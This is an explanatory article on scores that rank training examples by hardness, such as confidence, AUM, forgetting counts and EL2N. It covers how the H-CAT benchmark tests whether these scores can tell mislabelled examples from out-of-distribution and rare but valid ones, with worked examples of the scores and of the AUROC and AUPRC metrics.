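# How well confidence, margin and gradient scores find mislabelled and atypical training examples

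## Types of hard training example and how detection is measured

A hardness score ranks training examples by how hard they are for a machine-learning model to learn. Researchers use these scores to clean a dataset, to shrink it so that training takes less compute, to decide what further data to collect, or to study how models learn. Most of the common scores come from recording a model's behaviour during training. Some use the probability the model assigns to the example's label, some use the gap between the output for that label and the highest output for any other label, and some use the size of the update the example would cause to the model.

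Training examples can be hard for different reasons. A photograph of a car labelled "truck" is hard to learn, and so is a correctly labelled photograph of a car taken from an odd angle. Someone cleaning the dataset would want to fix or delete the first and keep the second. The papers that introduced the common scores mostly left open whether those scores can separate the two.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, 50,000 of them for training. It has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) with 6,000 pictures each. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) used it in a benchmark of hardness scores, the Hardness Characterization Analysis Toolkit (H-CAT), partly because under 0.5% of its labels are wrong, compared with more than 5% in the much larger ImageNet collection. Testing how many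 planted label errors a score detects requires a dataset whose labels were nearly clean to begin with.

### How a classifier learns

To a classifier, a CIFAR-10 photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers: the red, green and blue brightness of each of 32 × 32 pixels. The classifier combines these numbers with its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and produces ten outputs, one per class. The outputs are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and only its distance from the other logits matters. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities that add up to one:

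$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a three-class model assigns a photograph of a car logits of 3 for automobile, 2 for truck and 0 for dog, the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the given label, meaning the label recorded in the dataset, whether right or wrong. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the given label. Here the loss is 0.35 if the given label is "automobile", 1.35 if it is "truck" and 3.35 if it is "dog". A plausible wrong label therefore produces a smaller loss than an absurd one.

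The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step computes this gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. H-CAT's runs lasted 10 or 20 epochs with batches of 32, so an epoch on 50,000 pictures took about 1,560 steps. One can also compute the gradient of an output with respect to the pixels, which shows how much a small change in the picture would change that output.

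A large network can eventually fit even randomly assigned labels, so wrong labels are hard to identify from its final state and easier to identify from its behaviour during training. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains why, using the example of a bird labelled "dog". Weight updates from that picture push the network towards "dog", while updates from correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird", and for much of training the second push is stronger. Statistics that track one example over the epochs are called training dynamics, a term from *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020).

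### Wrong labels, foreign inputs and rare inputs

H-CAT sorts hard examples into three types with six main subtypes. Each example pairs an input $x$ with a label $y$, and the types differ in which of the two is unusual.

| Type | Unusual part | A CIFAR-10 case | How H-CAT plants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled, uniform | Label | A frog marked "ship" | Picks a class at random |
| Mislabelled, asymmetric | Label | Birds often marked "airplane", seldom "frog" | Draws random class-to-class error rates |
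| Mislabelled, instance-dependent | Label | A boxy car marked "truck" | Applies a table of confusable classes |
| Out-of-distribution, near | Input | A horse under heavy pixel noise | Adds noise, or alters texture by edge detection and smoothing |
| Out-of-distribution, far | Input | A handwritten digit marked "frog" | Swaps in pictures from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits |
| Atypical | Input | A dog half out of the frame | Shifts the picture so that part is lost, or magnifies it twofold |

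Mislabelling turns $(x, y)$ into $(x, y^*)$, which changes the probability of each label given the picture but not the pictures themselves. Under uniform noise a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, so each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 has a chance of 1/9. Under asymmetric noise the chance $p_{ij}$ of labelling class $i$ as class $j$ varies from pair to pair. Under instance-dependent noise the chance, $p_{ij}(x)$, also depends on the individual picture. Human errors tend to be of this kind, as when an annotator mistakes a particular car for a truck.

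H-CAT plants these errors in a cruder way than it defines them. A table in the toolkit's tutorial lists the wrong labels each class can receive. For example, automobiles can be labelled "truck", and cats and horses can be labelled "dog". Every car is equally likely to be labelled "truck", however little it resembles one. By the formula, these errors depend only on the class, so they are asymmetric noise with hand-picked class pairs. They are still a harder test than randomly drawn pairs because many of the paired classes look alike, but they don't reproduce mistakes that annotators make because a picture is ambiguous.

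In an out-of-distribution (OOD) example, the input changes and the label stays the same, so $(x, y)$ becomes $(x^*, y)$. The new input is one that the original source of pictures would not produce. Near OOD inputs are corrupted versions of ordinary ones, and far OOD inputs are unrelated to the dataset. This definition is only accurate if the old label still fits. It does for a noisy picture of a horse, but not for a handwritten 7 labelled "frog", since none of the dataset's ten classes is right for a 7.

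Atypical examples are rare inputs with correct labels. In the formal definition, they have a small but positive probability under the data distribution, whereas out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs have zero probability. Nobody can measure that difference directly from a finite set of photographs, so the line between the two is partly a matter of judgement, and other researchers draw it differently. *OODBench* (2026), a test set for models that handle images and text, also places hard examples in the sparse tail of the training distribution, but it counts abnormal forms of the pictured object as OOD. A strangely shaped dog would therefore be atypical in H-CAT but OOD in *OODBench*.

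The type of hard example determines what to do once a score has flagged it. Seedat and colleagues treat OOD examples as likely errors to filter out. They would keep atypical examples, and suggest that a dataset's owner may need to collect more of them, because the model has seen few or none like them. Pleiss and colleagues similarly assume that a bird marked "dog" hurts a model's ability to generalise, while a common dog (a golden retriever catching a frisbee) and a dog of an uncommon breed both help. Deleting the hardest 5% of a dataset could therefore remove its errors or its rarest valid cases, depending on which the score has flagged.

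Hard examples can be mostly mislabelled rather than difficult but valid. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) took the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which people had relabelled from scratch, and found 1,892 that all 66 classifiers tested got wrong. Among those for which the relabelling gave a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object, the kind a person looking for hard pictures would want. Selecting the same number of images for which the classifiers' average confidence in the label was lowest gave 58% wrong labels. The classifiers had not trained on these images, so the figures do not carry over directly to scores computed during training.

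Some researchers still score all types of hard example together. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a paper on image models in the sciences, rescales several hardness scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages them into a single value meant to cover mislabelled, ill-posed and atypical examples. This average may be adequate for judging whether a dataset is hard overall, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to delete a particular image.

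### Detection as a ranking

A hardness score ranks the training examples. Flagging some of them as hard requires a threshold, and many papers that propose scores do not specify one. H-CAT therefore evaluates the ranking itself. It plants hard examples, records which ones they are, computes each score, and reports two numbers that measure how near the top of the ranking the planted examples come. Some scores are low for hard examples and others are high, so the evaluator has to make them all point the same way before ranking.

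AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen hard example ranks as harder than a randomly chosen easy one. AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are hard, and recall is the share of hard examples that have been flagged. In practice, one goes down the ranking and averages the precision measured at each hard example, which is called average precision.

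Here is an invented ranking of ten pictures, hardest first, where the task is to find wrong labels. Four labels are wrong.

| Rank | Picture and given label | Label wrong? | Correct labels ranked below it | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frog, "ship" | Yes | 6 | 1/1 |
| 2 | Dog of a rare breed, "dog" | No | | |
| 3 | Bird, "dog" | Yes | 5 | 2/3 |
| 4 | Horse, "airplane" | Yes | 5 | 3/4 |
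| 5 | Cat, "cat" | No | | |
| 6 | Deer, "deer" | No | | |
| 7 | Ship, "ship" | No | | |
| 8 | Car, "truck" | Yes | 2 | 4/8 |
| 9 | Truck, "truck" | No | | |
| 10 | Airplane, "airplane" | No | | |

Four wrong labels and six correct ones make 24 pairs of one wrong and one correct label. The wrong label ranks higher in 18 of them (6 + 5 + 5 + 2), so AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75. AUPRC is the average of the precision at each wrong label (1, 0.667, 0.75 and 0.5), which is 0.73.

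The rare dog at rank 2 counts as a mistake here because its label is right. If the task were to find anything unusual, the dog would count as a success. Under this broader definition of "hard", there would be five hard pictures and 25 pairs, so AUROC would rise to 22/25 = 0.88 and AUPRC to 0.925, even though the scores and ranking would not change.

AUROC and AUPRC also respond differently when a score improves. Suppose a better score swapped either ranks 2 and 3 or ranks 7 and 8. Either swap puts one more pair in the right order and raises AUROC to 19/24, or 0.79. AUPRC rises to 0.81 with the first swap but only to 0.75 with the second. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved in general that correcting any one pair of misordered neighbours adds the same amount to AUROC, but adds more to AUPRC the higher the pair is ranked.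 They dispute the widespread belief that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare, and argue that the choice depends on how the scores will be used. Someone with the money to recheck 500 labels out of 50,000 cares mostly about the top of the list, so AUPRC is more relevant to them.

AUROC and AUPRC mean little without the values a random ranking would get. A random ranking is equally likely to put either example of a hard–easy pair first, so its AUROC is 0.5 on average, whatever the share of hard examples. Its expected precision at every depth is about the share of hard examples in the whole set, so its AUPRC is close to that share. In *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on film editing, random scores for 10,000 items give an average precision of 0.2 when 20% of the items are positive and 0.8 when 80% are. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under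 the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, found the same pattern over 100 random runs at each of many ratios, but they warn that a single lucky run can reach an AUROC of about 0.75.

For short lists, the share of hard examples only approximates the AUPRC expected from a random ranking. *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* (Bestgen, 2015) derives the exact value, which is 0.529 rather than 0.4 for ten items of which four are positive. The invented ranking above, at 0.73, therefore beats chance by less than the approximation suggests. The gap falls below 0.01 from about 600 items, so the share of hard examples is an adequate baseline for a training set of 50,000.

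In H-CAT, far OOD and atypical examples make up 5% to 25% of the data, and the other hard types make up 10% to 50%. The chance level of AUPRC equals the share of hard examples, so H-CAT's scores should be read relative to that share. An AUPRC of 0.5 is five times the chance level when 10% of the examples are hard, but equal to it when 50% are.

### What earlier papers had tested

Before running their own benchmark, Seedat and colleagues reviewed how the original papers had evaluated 18 methods for scoring hardness. They criticised many of the papers for not measuring detection. These papers printed a few flagged images for the reader to inspect, or showed that a model did better once the flagged examples were removed, which does not show what kind of example the score had flagged. They also objected that most of the papers that did measure detection tested only one type of hard example, usually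 uniform label noise, which is the simplest to produce.

The survey found that 7 of the 18 methods had any quantitative detection test. Only Cleanlab, which estimates how often each class is mistaken for each other class, had one on instance-dependent label noise. Only Data Shapley, which values an example by its contribution to the trained model, had one on both wrong labels and OOD inputs. For the well-known scores based on confidence and on the size of the weight gradient, the survey found only qualitative evidence. No method had a quantitative test on far OOD inputs or on atypical examples, the type that a cleaning procedure most needs to leave alone.

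## Scores computed from confidence, margin and loss during training

A training program normally uses each example's logits, probabilities and loss to update the weights, then discards them. Data Maps, Data-IQ, mean loss, AUM and forgetting counts record these values over the epochs and summarize them as one or two numbers per example. The five methods can rank the same examples differently, even though they all work from the same outputs.

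Suppose that a network has to tell cars from trucks, and that four of its training pictures are labelled "truck". One shows an ordinary truck, which is easy to learn. One shows a truck from an odd angle, an atypical example that the network learns late. One shows a car labelled "truck" by mistake. The last is ambiguous, so blurred that it could be either.

### Data Maps

Swayamdipta and colleagues designed Data Maps for text datasets. The method gives each example two numbers. Confidence is the probability $p_e$ that the model assigns to the given label after epoch $e$, averaged over all $E$ epochs. Variability is the standard deviation of the same probabilities:

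$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e \qquad\qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_e - \hat\mu\right)^2}$$

Confidence is the probability a network assigns to an example's given label, even when it favours another class. A network that is 95% sure a picture shows a car has a confidence of 0.05 in the label "truck". Low confidence marks an example as hard. The table gives invented probabilities of "truck" for the four pictures, and its last column is for Data-IQ.

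| Picture, labelled "truck" | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Confidence | Variability | Data-IQ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck (easy) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.097 |
| Truck from an odd angle (atypical) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.175 |
| Car (mislabelled) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.086 |
| Blurred vehicle (ambiguous) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.245 |

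Confidence ranks the mislabelled car as hardest and the ordinary truck as easiest, but the atypical truck and the blurred vehicle tie at 0.50. Variability separates these two, because the probability for the atypical truck climbs from 0.2 to 0.9 while the probability for the blurred vehicle stays near 0.5. Variability alone cannot rank the examples by hardness, because the mislabelled car has the lowest variability of the four and the ordinary truck has higher variability than the blurred vehicle.

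Swayamdipta and colleagues plot confidence against variability and call the plot a data map. They call examples with high confidence and low variability "easy to learn", those with low confidence and low variability "hard to learn", and those with high variability "ambiguous". They drew these maps for four text datasets with RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model. One dataset was SNLI, about 550,000 sentence pairs for which the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Most examples fell in the easy region, and many of those in the hard region had wrong labels.

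Dataset Cartography tested these scores on WinoGrande, a set of 40,000 fill-in-the-blank questions, by flipping 1% of the labels, retraining the model and trying to identify the flipped examples from a single score. Confidence reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 100%, while variability reached only 70%. The flipped examples were chosen from those the model had found easy to learn, to avoid examples whose labels were already wrong. The test therefore included no wrong labels on unusual inputs and provides little evidence about whether confidence can tell a wrong label from a rare but correct one.

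The region names can also mislead. By Swayamdipta and colleagues' definition, the "ambiguous" picture among the four is the atypical truck, which has a variability of 0.27, not the blurred vehicle that could belong to either class.

### Data-IQ

The main criticism of data maps in *Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica and colleagues, 2022) is that they can miss ambiguous examples. If a model gives an example a probability of exactly 0.5 at every epoch, the example's variability is zero, so a data map does not count it as ambiguous, although the model stays uncertain about it throughout training.

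Data-IQ replaces variability with the average of $p_e(1-p_e)$. This product is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and falls to zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Seedat and colleagues derive it by treating the question "does the model predict the given label?" as a coin toss that succeeds with probability $p_e$. The variance of one toss is $p_e(1-p_e)$. Over a whole training run, the total variance splits into two parts:

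$$\underbrace{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\hat\sigma^2}_{\text{Data Maps}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(1-p_e)}_{\text{Data-IQ}}$$

The Data Maps part is the square of variability. The Data-IQ paper calls it epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model and which more data could reduce. It calls the Data-IQ part aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data themselves and which only better input features could reduce. The total is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both the atypical truck and the blurred vehicle. The truck's total is 0.075 epistemic and 0.175 aleatoric, and the blurred vehicle's is 0.005 epistemic and 0.245 aleatoric.

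An example's Data-IQ uncertainty can be calculated from its confidence and variability by subtraction. Data-IQ therefore adds no information to a data map and only changes the boundaries between the groups.

Data-IQ's uncertainty also has to be read together with confidence. The ordinary truck and the mislabelled car have almost the same uncertainty, 0.097 and 0.086, because $p(1-p)$ is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Seedat and colleagues group examples using both scores. An example whose uncertainty is below the dataset's median is "easy" if its confidence is above an upper threshold and "hard" if its confidence is below a lower one. All other examples are "ambiguous". With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, the ordinary truck is easy, the mislabelled car is hard, and the atypical truck and the blurred vehicle are both ambiguous. Variability would work better here for someone who wants to keep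 rare valid examples and discard undecidable ones.

The main evidence for Data-IQ's version is that its rankings are consistent between models. Seedat and colleagues trained several differently built models on each of four medical datasets, and on all four, Data-IQ's rankings agreed better from model to model than those of the other scores, including Data Maps. Part of this agreement probably follows from the formula. When a model's probabilities don't move much between epochs, $\hat\sigma^2$ is close to zero and Data-IQ's uncertainty is nearly a fixed function of confidence. Consistency between models also doesn't show that a score picks out the right examples. And the term "aleatoric" is too strong for a number that depends on how quickly the model learns. The atypical truck's label isn't uncertain, but the truck gets nearly twice the uncertainty of the ordinary one because the network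 was slow to learn it.

The medical datasets also show that examples with low confidence can be labelled correctly. In Data-IQ's hard group, Seedat and colleagues found severely ill patients who survived and mildly ill patients who died. Their labels recorded real outcomes that a model could not have predicted from the features it had.

Data-IQ works with any model that trains in stages and can be saved along the way, not only neural networks. Gradient-boosted trees, for example, add small decision trees one at a time, and Data-IQ uses the model saved after each stage as it would use a neural network saved after each epoch.

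In the H-CAT benchmark, Seedat and colleagues score hard examples for both Data Maps and Data-IQ mainly by confidence, and use the uncertainty measures only to separate out ambiguous examples. The two methods are therefore likely to get similar results in H-CAT, and this similarity should not count as two separate pieces of evidence.

### Mean loss

H-CAT averages an example's cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, over the epochs, and a high average means the example is hard. Because the average of logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean, mean loss ranks examples by the geometric mean of $p$ over the epochs, while confidence ranks them by the ordinary mean. The geometric mean falls sharply when $p$ is close to zero in even one epoch.

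This is enough to change the ranking. The atypical truck and the blurred vehicle have the same confidence, but the truck's mean loss is 0.86 and the blurred vehicle's is 0.70, because the truck's low starting probability of 0.2 raises its mean loss more than its final 0.9 lowers it. In a more extreme case, a picture with probabilities of 0.0001, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99 has a confidence of 0.74, which suggests it is fairly easy, but its mean loss is 2.31, close to the mislabelled car's 2.48.

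*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) uses a score called Small Loss, which is the loss of the finished model with no averaging over epochs. On the four pictures, the last epoch's loss alone would clearly separate the atypical truck (0.11) from the mislabelled car (1.61). But a large network may have memorised the wrong labels by the end of training, which makes their final loss small too. Averaging over epochs includes the losses from before memorisation, but it also raises the score of examples that the network was merely slow to learn.

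### AUM

The margin of an example is the logit of its given label minus the largest other logit. Pleiss and colleagues average it over $T$ epochs to get the area under the margin:

$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z_y^{(t)} - \max_{i\neq y} z_i^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $z_y^{(t)}$ is the logit of the given label $y$ at epoch $t$. The margin is positive when the given label has the highest logit and negative when another class has a higher one. A low AUM indicates a hard example, and a strongly negative AUM means that the network ranked another class above the given label for most of training.

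Under softmax, the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margin is $\ln(p_y/p_r)$, where $p_r$ is the highest probability among the other classes. With only two classes, $p_r = 1 - p_y$, so the AUM of the four pictures can be calculated from the probabilities already given.

| Picture, labelled "truck" | Confidence (low = hard) | Mean loss (high = hard) | AUM (low = hard) |
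|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | 0.86 | 0.17 | 2.54 |
| Truck from an odd angle | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Car | 0.10 | 2.48 | −2.37 |
| Blurred vehicle | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

All three scores rank the mislabelled car as hardest and the ordinary truck as easiest. Confidence ties the atypical truck with the blurred vehicle, while mean loss ranks the atypical truck as harder and AUM ranks it as slightly easier.

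With more than two classes, confidence and margin can differ much more. Suppose the given label has a probability of 0.3 in a ten-class task. If one other class has the remaining 0.7, the margin is −0.85 and the network predicts that class. If the nine other classes share the 0.7 equally, the margin is +1.35 and the network predicts the given label. Confidence is 0.3 in both cases. AUM therefore depends on whether the network concentrates the remaining probability on one other class, as it does when a bird is labelled "dog".

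Pleiss and colleagues followed the margins of one correctly labelled and one mislabelled CIFAR-10 image through training. The margins crossed several times, so a single epoch could easily have given the wrong order, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs. Averaging also made the ranking depend less on the network. Between networks of different depth and design, AUM rankings had a correlation of at least 98%, compared with about 75% for both training loss and margins without the running average. Since a plain margin did no better than the loss, much of AUM's consistency probably comes from the averaging, which might make loss rankings more consistent too.

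### Setting a threshold with a fake class

AUM has no natural cut-off. Pleiss and colleagues randomly mislabelled 40% of the examples in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, AUM ranged from about −4 to 2 and most of the negative values belonged to mislabelled examples, so a cut-off at zero would have worked tolerably. On CIFAR-100, AUM ranged from about −7 to 5, and the same cut-off would have discarded up to 40% of the correctly labelled examples.

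Their solution is to plant examples that are certain to be mislabelled and see how low those score. It works as follows.

1. From $N$ training examples in $c$ classes, choose $N/(c+1)$ at random and relabel them as belonging to a new class that does not exist. For 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, that is about 4,090.
2. Add an output for the fake class and train the network until the point where the training schedule first lowers the learning rate (the size of each weight update). Record the AUM of every example.
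3. Find the 99th percentile of the AUM values of the fake-class examples.
4. Flag every other example whose AUM is at or below that value.
5. Repeat the run with a different set of fake-class examples, to judge the ones that the first run used up.

The fake class has to be new because giving the planted examples random labels from the existing classes would accidentally correct some mislabelled pictures. The network has nothing general to learn about a class of randomly chosen pictures, so it can fit those labels only by memorising them, as it does with ordinary wrong labels. Stopping training early keeps it from memorising many such labels.

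Pleiss and colleagues also describe a case where the method fails. If annotators label 40% of all birds "dog" and make no other mistakes, the network learns to give every bird a probability of about 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "dog". By the log-ratio formula, a bird labelled "dog" then has a margin of about −0.4 and a correctly labelled bird about +0.4. A bird in the fake class has a probability of only about 1/11 for its label, so its margin is near −1.8. The threshold is therefore far below the margins of the birds labelled "dog", and the method misses them, although they still score lower than the correctly labelled birds.

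H-CAT leaves out methods that change how a network trains or that need repeated training, and it computes AUM as the average margin, without the fake class used to set the threshold. It therefore doesn't test how well the threshold works.

### The effect of logit scale

A margin has no upper or lower limit, while a probability lies between 0 and 1. If a three-class network produces the logits (2, 5, 1) for an example whose given label is the first class, the margin is 2 − 5 = −3 and the probability of the given label is 0.047. Multiplying the logits by three, to (6, 15, 3), keeps the classes in the same order but changes the margin to −9 and the probability to about 0.0001.

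These changes affect an average over epochs by very different amounts. The margin has tripled, so it lowers the example's AUM three times as much. The probability has dropped by less than 0.05, which hardly affects confidence. The loss has risen from 3.1 to 9.0, much like the margin. For easy examples, the loss behaves more like the probability. If the given label were the second class, the margin would rise from 3 to 9, but the loss would fall only from 0.07 to 0.0001. AUM can therefore spread out both the very hard and the very easy examples, while mean loss spreads out only the very hard ones and confidence compresses both ends. However, epochs in which a network produces large logits count for more in AUM, whatever the reason for their size.

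Some papers change the formula without changing the name. Chibane and colleagues write AUM with probabilities in place of logits, which makes the score bounded. The two sets of logits above then give −0.89 and −1.00. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) builds data maps with the given label's logit in place of confidence. A single logit is a poor substitute, because adding 10 to every logit raises it by 10 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The margin doesn't change either, because the 10 cancels out.

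Probabilities can also be systematically too high or too low. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Chibane and colleagues point out that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be underconfident about the rare classes, so a confidence-based score makes rare examples look mislabelled. They drew 100 points from two groups, 10% from one and 90% from the other, and flipped five labels in each. The ten points with the lowest AUM all belonged to the smaller group. In a collection of text messages that keyword rules had labelled as spam or legitimate, the five messages with the lowest AUM were all labelled "spam", the rarer class, and three of them really were spam.

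Calibration, which rescales the model's probabilities using a separate set of examples before the score is computed, can keep filtering from removing too many examples of rare classes. Over 19 text and tabular datasets, filtering by uncalibrated scores removed rare-class examples out of proportion to their share of the data, while filtering by calibrated scores removed them roughly in proportion. A few dozen examples were enough for the rescaling. The experiments used linear classifiers, which cannot memorise labels as easily as deep networks, so the size of the benefit for image networks is still unknown.

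### Forgetting counts

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, record only whether the network classifies an example correctly. A forgetting event happens when the network gets an example right at one check and wrong at the next. An example's score is its number of forgetting events during training, and a high score means the example is hard.

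For each example, the training program stores a counter and whether the previous prediction matched the given label. Each time the example comes up in a batch, the program checks the new prediction and adds one to the counter if the previous prediction matched the label and the new one doesn't. The count is a lower bound on the true number, because it misses any forgetting that reverses between two appearances. Checking every example after every weight update would take far too much computation.

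The network classifies the ordinary truck correctly in all four epochs, so the truck's forgetting count is 0. It gets the atypical truck wrong twice and then right twice, which also gives 0 because it never forgets the truck after learning it. The blurred vehicle has a count of 1 if ties at 0.5 are always broken the same way. The network never predicts the mislabelled car's given label, so it cannot forget it, and the car's raw count is also 0.

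Toneva and colleagues handle the last case by ranking examples that the network never learns as if they were forgotten infinitely often. This moves the mislabelled car from the easy end of the ranking to the hard end. The formula in H-CAT's appendix only adds one at each drop and has no such rule. Taken literally, it would rank an example that the network never learns alongside the easiest ones.

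The forgetting count also needs a long training run. Toneva and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and found that the ranking of examples settled after about 75, though 25 gave a reasonable approximation. An example seen once per epoch can have at most five forgetting events in ten epochs, so runs as short as H-CAT's produce many ties. Even in the long runs, 31% of the CIFAR-10 training images had no forgetting events in any of five repetitions, so the count cannot rank them against each other.

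The number of forgetting events is a coarse measure, but it tracks the margin fairly closely. Toneva and colleagues averaged each example's margin over the moments when the network forgot it. This average had a rank correlation of −0.74 with the number of forgetting events, so the network tended to be more badly wrong on examples it forgot more often. When 20% of CIFAR-10 examples were given random wrong labels, the examples forgotten most often were mislabelled.

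### What the scores cost

All of these scores reuse outputs that one training run produces anyway, as does EL2N, which measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the given label. Scores that need a separate gradient for each example require more computation. Storing every logit from a 20-epoch run on CIFAR-10 takes about 40 megabytes (50,000 × 10 × 20 = 10 million numbers), and keeping only running averages takes much less.

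The formulas for confidence and variability use the model as it stands at the end of each epoch, but the outputs produced during training come from weights that change from batch to batch. Scoring every example with the same weights requires running the whole training set through the network again. The multi-source active learning paper did this every half epoch for its 60,000 examples. Each such pass skips the gradient computation, so it takes less compute than an epoch of training, but it still adds to the total.

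Shorter runs can reduce the computation these scores require. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that variability from a run they stopped early correlated well with variability from a full run. AUM's threshold procedure takes two runs, but each stops at the first drop in learning rate, roughly halfway through a normal schedule, so together they take about as much computation as training one network. The procedure only produces a list of suspected mislabelled examples, so training a model on the cleaned data takes further computation.

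A smaller network can also compute the scores for a larger one. Toneva and colleagues computed forgetting counts with ResNet18, which took two hours to train, and used them to choose training data for a WideResNet, which took eight. The WideResNet performed almost as well when trained without the 30% of examples that ResNet18 had forgotten least. This supports using a smaller network's scores to find easy examples that can be removed. It is weaker support for using them to find wrong labels, which are among the examples forgotten most.

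## Scores computed from prediction error and gradients

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) introduced GraNd and EL2N to reduce the computation needed for training. The scores were meant to identify, within the first few epochs, examples that a network could do without. Forgetting counts could already identify such examples, but they take much of a training run to stabilize. *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients* (Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, 2020) introduced VoG for auditing, to give people a short list of difficult images to inspect.

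The meaning of a high value depends on these purposes. Paul and colleagues treat a high GraNd or EL2N as a reason to keep an example in a smaller training set, while someone cleaning a dataset would treat it as a reason to suspect the label. H-CAT uses a high value of any of the three scores as a sign that an example is hard.

| Score | What it measures | Gradient with respect to | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
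| GraNd | Length of the gradient of the loss | Weights | At one early epoch, averaged over training runs |
| EL2N | Length of the prediction error | None needed | At one early epoch, averaged over training runs |
| VoG | Change in the gradient of one logit | Input pixels | Over several checkpoints of one run |

### GraNd

GraNd is short for "gradient norm", and the norm of a list of numbers is its length: the square root of the sum of their squares. Let $g_t(x,y)$ be the gradient of an example's loss with respect to all the network's weights at time $t$ in training. Then

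$$\text{GraNd}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_t(x,y)\rVert_2$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over training runs that differ in their random starting weights and in the order of the batches.

Paul and colleagues justify the score by working out how much one example can matter in one training step. The step moves the weights by $-\eta$ times the sum of the examples' gradients, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the loss on some other example, with gradient $g^*$, then falls by $\eta$ times the dot product of $g^*$ with that sum. Leaving out example $j$ changes this fall by $\eta\, g^* \cdot g_j$. Since a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths,

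$$\lvert \text{change in the fall} \rvert \;\le\; \eta\,\lVert g^*\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert$$

The factor $\eta\lVert g^*\rVert$ is the same whichever training example we leave out, so only $\lVert g_j\rVert$ affects how the examples rank. An example with a small gradient can change the network's loss on other examples only slightly in that step.

As Paul and colleagues point out, examples with long gradients can still contribute little, because they can cancel one another out. The bound also covers only a single training step, and they extend it to a whole run only for a simplified network with one output and logit gradients that never change. For finding errors, a more serious limit is that the bound does not show whether an example helps or harms the network. A wrong label that makes the network worse and a rare, correctly labelled dog that makes it better can have gradients of the same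 length.

### From GraNd to EL2N

Computing a separate weight gradient for every example is awkward, and EL2N ("error L2 norm") is the shortcut. It needs only the predicted probabilities $p$ and the given label written as a one-hot vector $y$, with 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class:

$$\text{EL2N}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_t(x) - y\rVert_2$$

The link between the two scores is exact in the network's last layer. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features $h$, and the last layer computes the logit of class $k$ as $z_k = w_k \cdot h$, where $w_k$ holds the weights for that class. The cross-entropy loss is $-z_y + \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k - y_k$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $w_k$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,h$. Adding up the squares over all classes and taking the root gives

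$$\lVert \nabla_W\, \ell \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k (p_k-y_k)^2\,\lVert h\rVert^2} = \lVert p-y\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert$$

For one network at one point in training, the norm of the last layer's gradient therefore equals EL2N times the norm of the feature vector $h$. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, gives the same derivation for a one-layer classifier, where $h$ is the input image.

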